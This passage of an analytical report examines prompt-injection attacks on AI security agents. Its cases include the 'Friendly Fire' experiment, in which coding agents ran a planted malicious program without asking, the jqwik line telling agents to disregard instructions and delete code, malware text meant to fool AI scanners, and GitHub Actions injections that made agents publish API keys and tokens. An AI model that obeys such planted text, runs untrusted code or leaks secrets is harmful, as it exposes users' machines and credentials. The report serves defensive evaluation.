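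AWS does enforce some limits outside the model. Its network blocks requests to any address the customer has not listed as a target or as a service the application depends on. This would stop an agent from following a link to an unrelated site, a mistake Aikido Security reports in a small share of its own testing agents. But AWS warns that the agent may send test credentials to the listed services, so a customer who lists a fake sign-in service like Vervier's could still have those credentials stolen.

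PortSwigger now sells its own agents. *Introducing Burp AT* (Hutchings, 2026) announced the public beta of a testing agent that works inside Burp Suite. Burp's software, not the model, checks each of the agent's tool calls against the user's permissions and the list of permitted targets. Scripts the agent writes can bypass the target list, but a user must approve each script before it runs. The list would not prevent the account deletion or the key theft, because those requests go to the site under test. A user can guard against both by requiring approval for every request, but must then supervise the whole test.

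The AI-enhanced scans in Burp Suite DAST, PortSwigger's product for automated scanning, also block destructive types of web request, such as DELETE and PUT, and users cannot turn this off. However, ordinary web forms submit changes with POST requests, and a scanner could hardly test a form without sending them. If the safeguard allows POST requests, a hijacked scanner could still delete an account on many sites or publish a key in a comment.

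## A code reviewer that ran the malicious program it was checking

An agent can also look for flaws in software by reading the source code, without contacting a live system. This seems safer than testing a hostile server if the agent only reads the files, because a file does nothing until someone runs it. But many people give this work to general coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which have a shell and can run the code they review.

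On 8 July 2026, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group that often criticises AI companies, published "Friendly Fire", an attack on both products. They asked each agent to test the security of a software library, and the agent ran a malicious program they had placed in the library.

### A security test of geopy

The library was a modified copy of geopy, a widely used Python package for looking up map coordinates. The researchers added a few files and edited the README, the project's introductory document, to recommend running a script as a routine security check. That script started the malicious program. Geopy's own code used neither the script nor the program, so a developer who only used the library would not have triggered the attack.

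The user asked in one sentence for security testing of the folder. The agent explored the files, found the README's recommendation and opened the script. The script would start a program, so the agent examined that too. The researchers had disguised the program, and the agent concluded it was safe. It then ran the script without asking the user. In some runs it skipped the script and started the program directly.

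This gave the attacker remote code execution. The researchers did not try to gain more privileges or reach other machines, and the copy of the attack they published contains a harmless program. Unlike the password program that Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues used, the program in geopy contained malicious code, which the agent missed during a security review.

Milanov and Khlaaf wrote the attack for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it worked unchanged on Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In some runs, Sonnet 5 noticed that the added files did not belong to the official geopy. In others, Opus 4.8 noticed that the program was not what the surrounding files suggested, but both models ran it anyway. A security review should report an unexplained program inside a library, so these models had found evidence of a problem and failed to act on it.

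The AI Now Institute reports that its researchers repeated the attack successfully many times, but not how many attempts they made or how many failed. Without a success rate, readers can't tell how reliable the attack is or whether the newer models resist it more often than Sonnet 4.6 does. Even a low rate could be enough for an attacker who has tampered with a popular library, because many users would scan the same files.

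The researchers considered two kinds of attacker, a maintainer who attacks their own project's users and an outsider who breaks into a project and changes its files. An outsider did this to the machine-learning library PyTorch Lightning in 2026. Some companies install updates automatically and might use an agent to check each one for tampering, but checking a tampered update would start the attack.

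Earlier attacks through code repositories mostly used configuration files, which control how the agent behaves. Claude Code asks users whether they trust a folder before it accepts such files, and Anthropic had released three patches for attacks of this type in six months. Reading a README does not trigger this question. The researchers also succeeded with files that the agents treat as standing instructions for a project. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether geopy's source code contained prompt injections, neither model found any.

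Milanov and Khlaaf told both companies about the attack, although it falls outside the companies' formal disclosure policies. Neither company had answered a request for comment when ITPro published *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity*.

### Permission settings that replace the user with a model

The attack needed a setting that lets a model approve commands a person would otherwise have to approve. In Claude Code, this setting is called auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026. Before then, users could approve each action themselves, set up a sandbox, or switch off all permission checks.

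Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the setting works. The agent can read and search files, and edit files inside the project, without approval. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a second model that allows or blocks them. The classifier first makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking. If it would block the action, it evaluates the same input again at greater length, which removes most false alarms.

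The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to persuade it to approve an action. It also does not receive the results of tool calls, so text planted in a file cannot reach it directly. If a file contains an instruction for the agent to send its passwords to an outside address, the classifier can still block the request because the user did not ask for anything like that.

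Friendly Fire seems to exploit the same design. The user had asked for a security test, and the agent's tool call ran a security script from the project under test, which looks reasonable from those two facts alone. The danger was in the script and the program, whose contents reached the agent only as tool results. Anthropic designed the classifier to examine scripts that the agent writes, but this one came from the attacker.

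That explanation is an inference from Anthropic's description, since the brief does not include the classifier's decisions. One of Anthropic's default rules blocks code cloned from outside repositories, which should have helped. But the classifier also trusts the repository the user is working in, and it may have treated a copy of geopy on the user's own disk as that repository.

Auto mode has another defence, a probe that scans everything the agent reads. If a passage looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the probe adds a warning to the agent's context. Such a probe has little to detect in a README that recommends a script, because legitimate projects contain the same kind of advice.

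Codex instead runs in a sandbox by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the sandbox blocks network access and lets the agent write only in its working folder. The agent can run commands within those limits without approval. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the setting that the researchers used, in which a separate agent reviews requests to go beyond the sandbox. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) give an example of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720.

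This makes the Codex result hard to interpret. If the script ran inside the sandbox, the reviewer had nothing to approve, and the malicious program started with no network access and permission to write only in the project folder. If the agent asked to run it outside the sandbox, the reviewer made a serious mistake by approving it. The brief does not say which happened. The security news site The Hacker News (2026) reports that the command ran directly on the host, with no sandbox. That fits Claude Code, where the sandbox is a separate option, but is hard to reconcile with Codex's defaults.

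The two companies also made opposite choices about what the approving model may read. OpenAI's reviewer receives relevant tool outputs and can look up missing information, so it could inspect a suspicious script, but this access also lets an attacker's text reach it. Anthropic's classifier is less exposed to such text but also less able to check what a script does.

In Anthropic's tests, its classifier let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined from this set, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's reviewer denied 99.3% of artificial prompt injection cases involving code execution, theft of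 secrets or uploads, but that testers still misled it into approving commands. They warn users not to treat it as a guarantee.

### The jqwik incident

Six weeks before Friendly Fire, a cruder instruction reached agents through a real library. Johannes Link, who maintains the Java testing tool jqwik, did not want AI agents to use it. Snyk's *Protestware by open source maintainer to hinder agentic coding* (2026) dates the incident to 25 May, when Link released version 1.10.0. That version added a line to the tool's output telling AI agents to disregard their previous instructions and delete all jqwik tests and code. The line was hidden from people who ran the tests in a terminal but visible to agents that read the raw output.

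TechSpot calls this a textbook prompt injection. It was unusual because the attacker was authorized to publish the software. Snyk points out that nobody had stolen a password or broken into anything. Checking that the package came from its maintainer would have found nothing wrong.

According to the AI Now Institute, Claude Code detected the instruction and stopped, but other agents did not. Playtech's *Experimentul care a păcălit AI-ul*, a Romanian article based on reporting by The Register, states that several agents obeyed and deleted important files from their users' projects. Neither source names those agents or counts the cases, so the incident is weak evidence for ranking products. In his defense, Link said he had only applied rules he had already published. After many complaints, he released a version that tells agents not to use the library and no longer asks them to delete anything.

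The jqwik line was easy to recognise because it contradicted the user's request, contained a destructive instruction and used a formula familiar since the first prompt injections in 2022. An agent could learn to reject lines like Link's from their wording alone. The README in geopy contained no orders, and its advice matched what the user wanted, so to reject it an agent would have to consider who wrote it and whether that person should decide what runs on the user's machine. Claude Code's success with jqwik is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle a more careful attacker, as Friendly Fire confirmed within weeks.

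### Whether agents should read untrusted code at all

The AI Now Institute recommends that no AI agent take in untrusted data if any of the following is true:

- The agent can run arbitrary code.
- The agent can reach security-critical systems, including the machine it runs on and remote services.
- The agent's output goes into an automated process that does not check it, or informs decisions about security or safety.

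The institute also discourages relying on a person to approve each command, because people under time pressure stop paying attention.

Friendly Fire supports the advice about running code. An agent without a shell or another tool that runs programs could not have started the malicious program in geopy, but it could still have reviewed the library. Claude Code's tools for reading and searching files cannot change anything on the machine, and with these alone an agent can trace how a program handles its input and point out likely flaws.

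The agent loses the ability to confirm a flaw by triggering it, so someone has to sort the real flaws from the false alarms. That takes time and may cancel much of the benefit. But the confirmation can happen separately, on a disposable machine that holds no secrets. The experiment is therefore an argument against having one agent both read a stranger's code and run it on a machine that matters.

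The institute doubts that isolation would be enough. Its researchers argue that an attacker who can run code inside a sandbox can search for a way out, and they cite two published flaws in Claude Code's sandbox. They did not attempt an escape, so Friendly Fire provides no evidence of how a well-isolated agent would have fared. The concern is still reasonable, because Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues found escape routes in penetration-testing tools. But they mostly blamed poor configuration, which developers can correct.

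The condition about output covers much more than the experiment tested. People review code for security to make security decisions, so the condition, taken literally, rules out even agents that can only read. The experiment gives some support for it, because the agent judged a malicious program safe, and an agent without a shell could have made the same mistake in a report. But a reviewer that misses some flaws, as human reviewers also do, is still useful to a company that does not treat a clean report as proof that the code is safe.

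In a separate summary for policymakers, the AI Now Institute goes further and advises organisations not to use agents in cyber defence, national security or critical infrastructure. It also claims that the mitigations engineers commonly use would fail against the attack. The researchers tested only one kind of mitigation, approval by a model, and did not test an agent without a shell or one confined to a disposable machine with no network access.

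### The case for using agents in defence

The institute's advice conflicted with what governments and companies were doing at the time. A US executive order of 2 June 2026 promoted AI in defensive security. In Anthropic's Project Glasswing, teams use AI to scan their own code and open-source libraries for flaws and to draft fixes. OpenAI's Daybreak programme includes Patch the Planet, which helps volunteer maintainers of open-source software analyse flaws and write, test and document patches.

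Supporters of these programmes expect attackers to use similar models to find the same flaws, so they want defenders to find and fix them first. Milanov and Khlaaf answer that AI companies have not substantiated their claims about what AI can do for attackers, and that the benefits of AI in defence are therefore uncertain while the risks are demonstrated. But in their brief they do not estimate how many flaws Glasswing or Daybreak has found or fixed, so they cannot show that critical software would be safer if the programmes stopped.

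Their doubt about the abilities of AI attackers has also become harder to maintain. ITPro has since reported OpenAI's claim that a new model found thousands of vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. The figure is the company's own and counts flaws found, not flaws fixed. If it is even roughly right, a model of similar ability would be valuable to an attacker, and leaving the flaws in place is dangerous too.

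An agent is also more exposed when it screens a stranger's library, all of which an attacker may have written, than when it scans its own team's code. Colleagues wrote most of that code, so an attacker first has to get text into the project, perhaps through an outside component. The brief's evidence concerns the screening of strangers' libraries, but its advice to policymakers covers both uses.

Eljan Mahammadli, head of AI provenance at the vendor Polygraf AI, accepts the diagnosis but rejects the conclusion. He argues in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* that no model update will fix the weakness. He blames a common design that puts untrusted data, command execution and sensitive systems into a single process, with only a safety classifier as protection. He recommends separating these and continuing to use AI in defence.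 His company may benefit from that advice, but the advice fits the experiment better than a general ban does, because Friendly Fire exploited that single-process design. Separation would make coding agents less convenient, though, since users choose them partly because one program can read, edit and run code without interruption.

### Anthropic's evidence for auto mode

When the researchers carried out the attack, users had to switch on auto mode themselves. A month later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Anthropic does not mention Friendly Fire in the announcement, but argues that a classifier protects users better than their own approval does.

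In one study, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests for approval. They refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands and allowed only six that a tester had refused. This is a strong argument against approval by hand, at least for commands whose danger is visible in the request. A request to run a project's security script is not clearly dangerous, so neither figure measures how often a person or a classifier would stop Friendly Fire.

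Anthropic also commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to test resistance to prompt injection. The firm ran each of 72 scenarios ten times against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none of the 720 attempts per model succeeded. The same attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Anthropic had no access to the scenarios beforehand, which makes the result more credible. But the firm had refined the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to the models it tested.

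The classifier contributed little to the zero, because the latest Claude models fell for only 0.09% of the attacks even with all permission checks off. One of the three models was Sonnet 5, which had run the malicious program in Milanov and Khlaaf's test, on a slightly older version of Claude Code. The two results are compatible because Trajectory Labs gave the agents a browser and looked for harms such as data theft, financial fraud and phishing. Resisting those attacks does not show that an agent will recognise a hostile program in a code repository.

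A third test better shows how the classifier handles deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared the successful ones with Anthropic, which then improved the classifier. On a separate set that Anthropic had not seen, the improved version caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed. Across both sets, the share of missed attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that these attacks were designed to find weaknesses and that the rate in ordinary use will differ. But an attacker who plants a program in a library is also looking for weaknesses, so the 7% is more relevant to Friendly Fire than a rate from ordinary use would be.

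The day after the announcement, Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, welcomed auto mode as an improvement over constant approval but asked for independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection. He imagined a package whose documentation tells the agent to download some files with a second package before running the tests, where the second package is malicious and steals whatever data it can reach. He could not see how any version of auto mode would prevent this. The scenario closely resembles Friendly Fire, since in both cases the command is a normal part of the job and the malicious code is inside the program it starts. Willison concluded that he should work on running agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

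Anthropic does not claim that auto mode removes the risk, and it still advises users to review Claude's actions themselves when they affect high-stakes production systems. The company and the institute therefore disagree less about critical infrastructure than their headlines suggest, although the institute does not trust human review either.

They may disagree more about who is responsible when an agent runs a stranger's code. In July, the security firm Wiz showed that a malicious repository could make several coding agents write to a sensitive file while the user believed they were editing a harmless one. *GhostApproval Symlink Flaws Could Let Malicious Repos Run Code* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports Anthropic's reply that the case was outside its threat model, because the developer had chosen to trust the folder and had approved the edit. *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin,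 2026) describes a later attack that made Claude Code run an attacker's code up to 80% of the time, and reports a similar answer, that the product was working as designed. That reasoning would fit Friendly Fire badly, because people often ask for a security review to decide whether to trust the code.

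## Malicious code that tells an AI scanner it is harmless

In the Friendly Fire experiment, the agents judged a malicious program safe and then ran it. Even when an agent doesn't run the program, a wrong judgement does harm if people install the software because a scanner marked it safe. Some attackers now put text in their code to get AI models to judge it safe.

### Samples found in the wild

Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes an early example, a program containing text that tells an AI model to forget its instructions, act as a calculator and reply that it has detected no malware. An anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded the program in June 2025 to VirusTotal, a service that checks suspicious files with many antivirus engines. The program, which its author apparently named Skynet, also reads files such as a victim's private login key and sets up a connection through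 Tor, a network that hides who is communicating.

Check Point gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1. Both ignored the text and continued their analysis. The program may never have had a victim, since Check Point mentions only the one upload and the code looked unfinished. It printed the stolen data on the screen instead of sending it anywhere.

The second example did spread. In December 2025, Koi Security, which sells software-screening tools, reported a malicious package on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code. Its name, eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2, imitates that of a popular tool for checking code style. When installed, the package sends the machine's environment variables, including secrets, to the attacker. In one line of the code, the attacker stored a sentence that the program never uses, asking the reader to forget everything it knows and claiming that the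 code is legitimate and has passed internal tests.

Koi does not know whether this sentence ever fooled a scanner, but its own scanner, which looks for such text, flagged the package because of it. Koi reported nearly 17,000 downloads, and The Hacker News (2025) reported 18,988. Mirrors and automated scanners also download packages from npm, so the number of affected developers is probably much lower.

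The planted sentence had little to do with how long the package stayed on npm. OSV's *MAL-2024-1019* (2024), an entry in a public vulnerability database, records that an automated project of the Open Source Security Foundation identified version 1.1.6 as malicious in February 2024 because it contacted a domain associated with malicious activity. But npm left the package up, and the attacker kept publishing new versions. According to Koi, no database flagged the later version that contained the planted sentence, although it stole data in the same way. OSV extended its entry to all versions in December 2025. Snyk's *eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2@0.0.1-security vulnerabilities* now lists the package under a version number that npm uses for placeholders, so npm has probably removed the malicious code.

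More capable attackers have since tried to stop the AI tool from completing its analysis instead. In 2026, SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* described a Mac backdoor containing 38 fake system messages intended to make an AI tool abort or refuse the analysis. SentinelLABS attributes the backdoor with high confidence to a group aligned with North Korea. An unfinished analysis helps the attacker if the company using the tool treats files without a verdict as safe, or if nobody has time to examine them.

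### Cloudflare's measurements

Cloudflare, which runs websites and programs for its customers, measured how much such text affects AI scanners. In March 2026, its threat research team, Cloudforce One, found a customer's script for Workers, Cloudflare's service for running small programs on its network. The script contained thousands of lines of notices to AI, in several languages, claiming that the code was safe.

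Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) tested seven models on 100 Workers scripts known to be malicious or abusive. Cloudflare scattered similar notices through the scripts as comments, which are notes for human readers that the computer ignores, then asked the models for verdicts in 18,400 calls. It does not name the models, but describes some as "frontier" and the others as cheaper, faster "non-frontier" models.

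Without planted comments, the models detected 67.3% of the malicious scripts on average. The detection rate of the most vulnerable model, one of the cheaper ones, fell from 90% to 67% when the scripts contained up to 20 comments. Adding many more comments often improved detection. With 1,000 comments, another cheap model flagged 91% of the scripts, and one frontier model's detection rate rose from 67% to 76%. Cloudflare attributes this to the models treating the repetition as a sign of fraud.

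Cloudflare also reports that detection fell to 53.3% when comments made up less than 1% of a file and rose to 99% when they made up more than 25%. It concludes that attackers do best with a small proportion of planted text. But file size could explain much of this difference, because the same 20 comments make up a smaller share of a larger file, and the models did much worse on large files whatever the comments said. They detected nearly all malicious scripts under 500 kilobytes, but only 12 to 18% of those over 3 megabytes. In one size range, adding 20 comments even raised detection by 4.9 percentage points.

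The study's most important result is the effect of script size. Attackers can hide a few malicious lines in a large, legitimate library without having to persuade the model that the code is harmless. The test may account for part of this effect, because 47 of the scripts exceeded the models' input limits, which ranged from 376 kilobytes to 2.8 megabytes. The researchers shortened those scripts and may have cut out malicious lines. Cloudflare says models also missed malicious code that fitted within their limits.

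The study has two other limits. All 100 scripts were malicious or abusive, so the study did not measure how often the models would flag harmless code, and a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The researchers also excluded malformed replies from their counts, although a scanner that returns one has not blocked the script, even if it was not deceived. Two frontier models produced such replies when a script contained 1,000 or more comments.

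### Why academic studies disagree

*LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) found that misleading comments planted in code had almost no effect on whether AI models detected security flaws. Thornton wrote 100 short programs, each with one flaw, and gave them to eight models with and without comments claiming, for example, that a security team had already approved the code. Claude Opus 4.6 detected 95% of the flaws without the comments and 94% with them. Across the eight models, the change ranged from a loss of about four percentage points to a gain of five, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

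In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) found that false notes about code can make models miss vulnerabilities. They gave the models real C and C++ functions from before and after a security fix, with notes that appeared to come from a static analyser, a program that checks code without running it. Some notes falsely stated that the code contained a safety check. Compared with true notes about the same operations, these lowered detection by 11 points for one model and by 13 to 19 points for four of seven others. Notes that falsely reported a missing check did no significant harm, because the models looked for the check and found it.

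Text outside the code can have a larger effect. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) kept the code the same and changed the author's reputation, the wording of the task or the result of an earlier scan. All eight models changed some of their verdicts. Reassuring text made most of them less willing to flag any code, vulnerable or safe. Alarming text made them more willing, but no better at telling vulnerable code from safe code. In a simulated review system, forged information about a code change and a fake scan report made a model miss up to 97% of the vulnerabilities it had previously detected.

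These results are compatible if planted text matters most when the model is unsure about the code. Thornton's programs were 15 to 60 lines long, and the commercial models found about nine in ten of the flaws without help. The only program on which the same comment misled several models had a complicated authorisation process. Shahriar and colleagues found that flaws that take reasoning to detect were 1.3 to 2 times as susceptible as those with a recognisable pattern. However, three open-source models in Thornton's test missed 28 to 47% of the flaws in uncommented code, and the misleading comments did not significantly increase their misses, which counts against this explanation.

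A scan report is probably also more likely to persuade a model than an author's praise of their own code, and a specific claim about one operation is harder to dismiss than a general assurance.

Thornton also wrote his comments in advance and did not revise them against the models. Liu and Gao describe a study in which Alexopoulos and colleagues did revise their text, and hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from production review systems, while blunt, ready-made text sometimes raised suspicion. Thornton's result is therefore reassuring about crude attacks, such as the sentence in the npm package, but provides little evidence about attackers who can test their text against the scanner before publishing.

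### How a fall in detection changes the number of missed packages

Suppose a registry receives 10,000 new packages in a month, of which 100 are malicious, and its AI scanner detects 90% of the malicious ones. The number it misses is the number of malicious packages multiplied by the share it fails to detect:

100 × (1 − 0.90) = 10

If planted text in every malicious package lowers detection to 67%, as it did for the most vulnerable model in Cloudflare's test, the scanner misses 33 of 100 malicious packages instead of 10. More than three times as many reach users, although detection falls by only about a quarter. If only 20 of the 100 contain planted text, the scanner misses 6 or 7 of those and 8 of the other 80, or about 15 in total.

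Now suppose the registry adds a second check that planted text cannot influence, and that this check catches 80% of the malicious packages the scanner misses. The number that reach users falls from 33 to about 7. The reduction is smaller if both checks tend to miss the same packages, such as very large ones.

A second check also produces more false alarms. If each check wrongly flags 1% of the 9,900 harmless packages, the scanner alone holds back 99 of them, and the two checks together hold back up to 198. Someone has to review these packages, or their developers have to wait.

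### Checking a scanner's verdict

Sandboxing the scanner would not change these numbers, because a sandbox limits the scanner's actions, not its conclusions. To catch a wrong verdict, the operator needs evidence the planted text had no way to influence.

Cloudflare recommends removing comments before the model reads the code, calling this simple and highly effective. Thornton tested it and advises against it. One of his four models, DeepSeek Chat, detected 93% of the flaws with misleading comments in place but 89% after comments were removed, perhaps because comments also help a model understand code.

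A more basic weakness of removing comments is that it would have left the planted text in both the Skynet program and the npm package. In each case the text was in a string, which is text that a program stores as data. A scanner could remove strings too, but they often contain evidence, such as the address where a program sends stolen data. File names, documentation and the author's description of a change can also carry planted text.

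Running the model both with and without comments avoids some of the loss. Thornton counted a flaw as detected if either run found it, and this recovered 20 of 57 flaws that the models had missed, compared with 17 for comment removal alone. The second run doubles the cost, and text in strings can still influence both runs. Code that gets different verdicts in the two runs also deserves a closer look, although verdicts sometimes differ by chance.

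Telling the model to distrust comments is less reliable. In Thornton's test, misleading comments caused 4 missed flaws with such a warning, down from 14 without it. But the best instruction Liu and Gao found did not work when they repeated the test on new data, and prompt-based defences also failed against Shahriar and colleagues' attack.

Static analysis is a stronger check because it applies fixed rules. Thornton ran static analysers first, then asked the models to verify what the analysers had flagged. This recovered 27 of the 57 missed flaws, the best result of the four defences he tested. However, the test favoured this method because he had confirmed beforehand that static tools could detect every flaw in his set. Real attackers try to avoid known patterns, and no static engine had detected the Mac backdoor when Paganini (2026) reported on it in *macOS.Gaslight*.

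Liu and Gao's results suggest that a static analyser's warnings are fairly safe to show to an AI model, which tends to check them, but that the analyser's assurances are riskier because the model tends to accept them. When the researchers had the model check each claim against the code in a separate call and then showed it which claims had failed, accuracy under false assurances rose by 12 points. For a second model, the gain was about half as large and not statistically significant.

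The operator can also run the suspicious program in a sandbox and record what it does. This sandbox isolates the sample, not the scanner, and is used to gather evidence. The npm package was first detected because it contacted a suspicious domain, and no text in its code could have changed that fact.

But a test run that shows no harmful behavior doesn't prove that a program is safe either, because malware can behave differently when it is being tested. Skynet checks disk names, running processes and other details for signs of a virtual machine, a simulated computer that analysts often use for such tests. Other malware waits before doing harm, or acts only on particular machines.

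Since each of these checks can miss something, no single model's "clean" verdict should be enough to release a package. A registry can let the model block packages or send them to a human reviewer, but still require a static check and a test run before any release. It should also hold back any package for which the model returns a refusal, an error or garbled text. Otherwise, an attacker can succeed by making the analysis fail, as the Mac backdoor's developer tried to do.

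Very large files need different handling because the models in Cloudflare's test missed most of the malicious ones even without planted text. Cloudflare recommends separating custom code from the legitimate libraries around it. If the original library is public, a program can compare it line by line with the copy in the file, so the model has to read only what the attacker could have added or changed.

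## AI reviewers and issue handlers in software build pipelines

Package scanners examine published software. Many projects also use agents earlier, in the build pipeline, to review proposed changes and sort incoming bug reports.

### Who can start a job on GitHub

Most of the documented attacks involve GitHub Actions, the pipeline service of GitHub, the largest site for sharing source code. A project's maintainers define each automated job in a file called a workflow, which lists the steps to run and the event that triggers them. When that event occurs, GitHub runs the steps on a temporary machine called a runner. One workflow might test every proposed change, and another might publish a new version each night.

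Many of these steps need credentials. GitHub gives each job a token, GITHUB_TOKEN, that lets it act on the project, for example by posting a comment. The maintainers decide what the token is allowed to do. They can also store other secrets, such as the key for an AI company's service or the token for publishing releases, and pass them to the jobs that need them.

Strangers can normally trigger two kinds of event in a public project. Anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue, a public message that reports a bug or requests a feature. They can also copy the project (a fork), change the code in the copy, and send the maintainers a pull request, which asks them to adopt the change.

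A job that tests a pull request runs code the sender wrote, and this code could read any secret on the runner and send it away. GitHub therefore withholds secrets by default from jobs started by a fork's pull request, as OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* notes. Maintainers can get around this with the pull_request_target trigger, which gives the job the project's secrets. It suits jobs that never run the new code, such as adding labels, but some projects also use it for jobs that do. StepSecurity describes a bot called hackerbot-claw that searched for such mistakes on its own and used one to steal a token from awesome-go, a list of software for the Go language.

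The default rule for forks covers only pull requests. A job started by an issue runs the project's own code and can receive its secrets. This was reasonable when issues were only text for people to read, but an agent with a shell can turn that text into commands. A stranger can then run a program of their choice in a job that has the project's secrets, which the rule for forks is meant to prevent.

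### Comment and Control

In April 2026, the security researcher Aonan Guan published attacks on three widely used agents that run in GitHub Actions. After breaking the first, he tested the others with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. Guan's account, reproduced in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), names the method after "command and control", the term for the channel through which an attacker directs hijacked machines. Attackers normally need a server for this, but in these attacks both the planted text and the stolen secrets travel through GitHub.

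The first agent was Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic component that maintainers add to a workflow to check pull requests for flaws. It pasted each pull request's title directly into the prompt. It also started Claude Code without limiting its tools and passed it every environment variable on the runner, including the secrets.

Guan opened a pull request with a title that appeared to close the prompt's description of the pull request, then added instructions for Claude to run some commands. Claude ran them and included the output in its report, which the component posted as a comment on the pull request. This publicly exposed an Anthropic API key and the job's GitHub token as a security finding. Both also appeared in the job's log, which maintainers rarely read, so an attacker could collect them there without leaving anything in the pull request's conversation.

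Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale for vulnerabilities, and paid Guan $100. It added a warning to the documentation and blocked the program he had used to list the runner's processes and their variables, but he points out that the agent could read the same variables another way. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, he did not attempt a full bypass after the fix, but he expects the method to work with a revised text because the reviewer still has many more tools than a security review needs.

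Anthropic's *Claude Code Security Reviewer* warns that the component is "not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and that maintainers should use it only on pull requests they trust. It recommends a GitHub setting that holds back the workflows of all external contributors until a maintainer has looked at the pull request. That would probably have stopped Guan's attack, because his pull request title was in plain view. But the agent also reads the changed files, where a maintainer could easily overlook a planted sentence. The advice also rules out much of what people want a security reviewer for, since a maintainer has to decide that a stranger's change is trustworthy before the reviewer can examine it.

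Anthropic's setup example uses the ordinary trigger for pull requests. With that trigger, a job started from a stranger's fork receives no API key, so the reviewer could not run or leak the key. The attack therefore needs a project that gives secrets to such jobs, or an attacker who can already create branches in the project. Guan acknowledges the default and writes that projects with the riskier configuration exist, but he does not estimate how many. The score of 9.4 describes how much harm a successful attack can do, not how many projects were vulnerable.

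Google's Gemini CLI Action handles issues, so the rule for forks didn't protect it. Its prompt included an issue's title, text and comments. The researchers opened an issue with an injection in the title and added comments with increasingly forceful instructions, until the agent posted its own Gemini API key as a public comment. Google paid $1,337. Guan told SecurityWeek that Google responded by adding protective wording to the agent's standing instructions but didn't change its tools. Such wording had achieved little in the earlier CAI experiment.

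GitHub Copilot Agent had the strongest protection. It takes an issue that a person assigns to it, works on the code and opens a pull request. GitHub had built three defences around the model:

- A filter removes secrets from the environment variables that the agent's shell receives.
- A scanner checks the agent's changes for anything that looks like a GitHub token before they leave the runner.
- A firewall limits network connections to a list of allowed addresses.

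Guan put his instructions in an HTML comment in a GitHub issue, which GitHub doesn't display but the agent reads. In the visible part, he asked for harmless debugging, so a maintainer would have no reason to avoid assigning the issue to Copilot. Copilot then listed the environment variables of every process on the runner, encoded the list and added it to its pull request as a file.

The filter failed because it covered only the shell, which could still read the full set of variables from other processes on the same machine. The scanner failed because it looks for the opening characters of GitHub's tokens, and encoding changes them. The firewall failed because the agent sent the data to GitHub, which the agent has to reach to do its job. The file contained four credentials, including a personal access token.

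GitHub first closed the report, calling the problem a known issue that it had been unable to reproduce. Guan then analyzed the filter's code to prove that GitHub had designed the product to prevent this kind of theft. GitHub reopened the report, paid $500 and described the exposure as a known architectural limitation that it was looking for ways to restrict.

The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* criticises the companies (Microsoft owns GitHub) for publishing no advisories and requesting no CVE numbers, the industry's identifiers for vulnerabilities. Many companies use CVE numbers to find out which of their programs need an update, so users of older versions had no warning. It is also hard to say which version is safe, because Anthropic and Google each made the demonstrated attack harder without removing the access that made it possible.

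### PromptPwnd

Guan calls his work the first public demonstration of a single injection pattern across three major agents. The pattern had been public since December 2025, when Daelman described it in *PromptPwnd* for Aikido Security, which sells tools for finding such flaws. Daelman's main example was Google's repository for Gemini CLI, where a Gemini agent read and sorted new issues. He tested the attack on a private copy with test credentials and never had access to Google's real tokens.

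The workflow copied the title and text of each new issue into environment variables, then inserted them into a prompt that asked the model to review them. Using variables is a sound defence against command injection, an older attack in which the shell runs part of a title as code, but the model still receives text written by a stranger.

The agent's environment held a Gemini API key, a Google Cloud access token and a GitHub token with read and write access to issues and pull requests. The agent's listed tools let it print text and let it view, comment on and edit issues. None of them let it contact an outside server.

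Daelman's issue began with a complaint about a broken login button, followed by a passage that looked like an addition to GEMINI.md, the file that holds a project's standing instructions for the agent. In that passage, Daelman instructed the agent to complete its usual steps and then replace the issue's text with two of its secrets, the Gemini key and the GitHub token. The agent did so with the editing command it was allowed to use. Daelman writes that the cloud token could have leaked in the same way.

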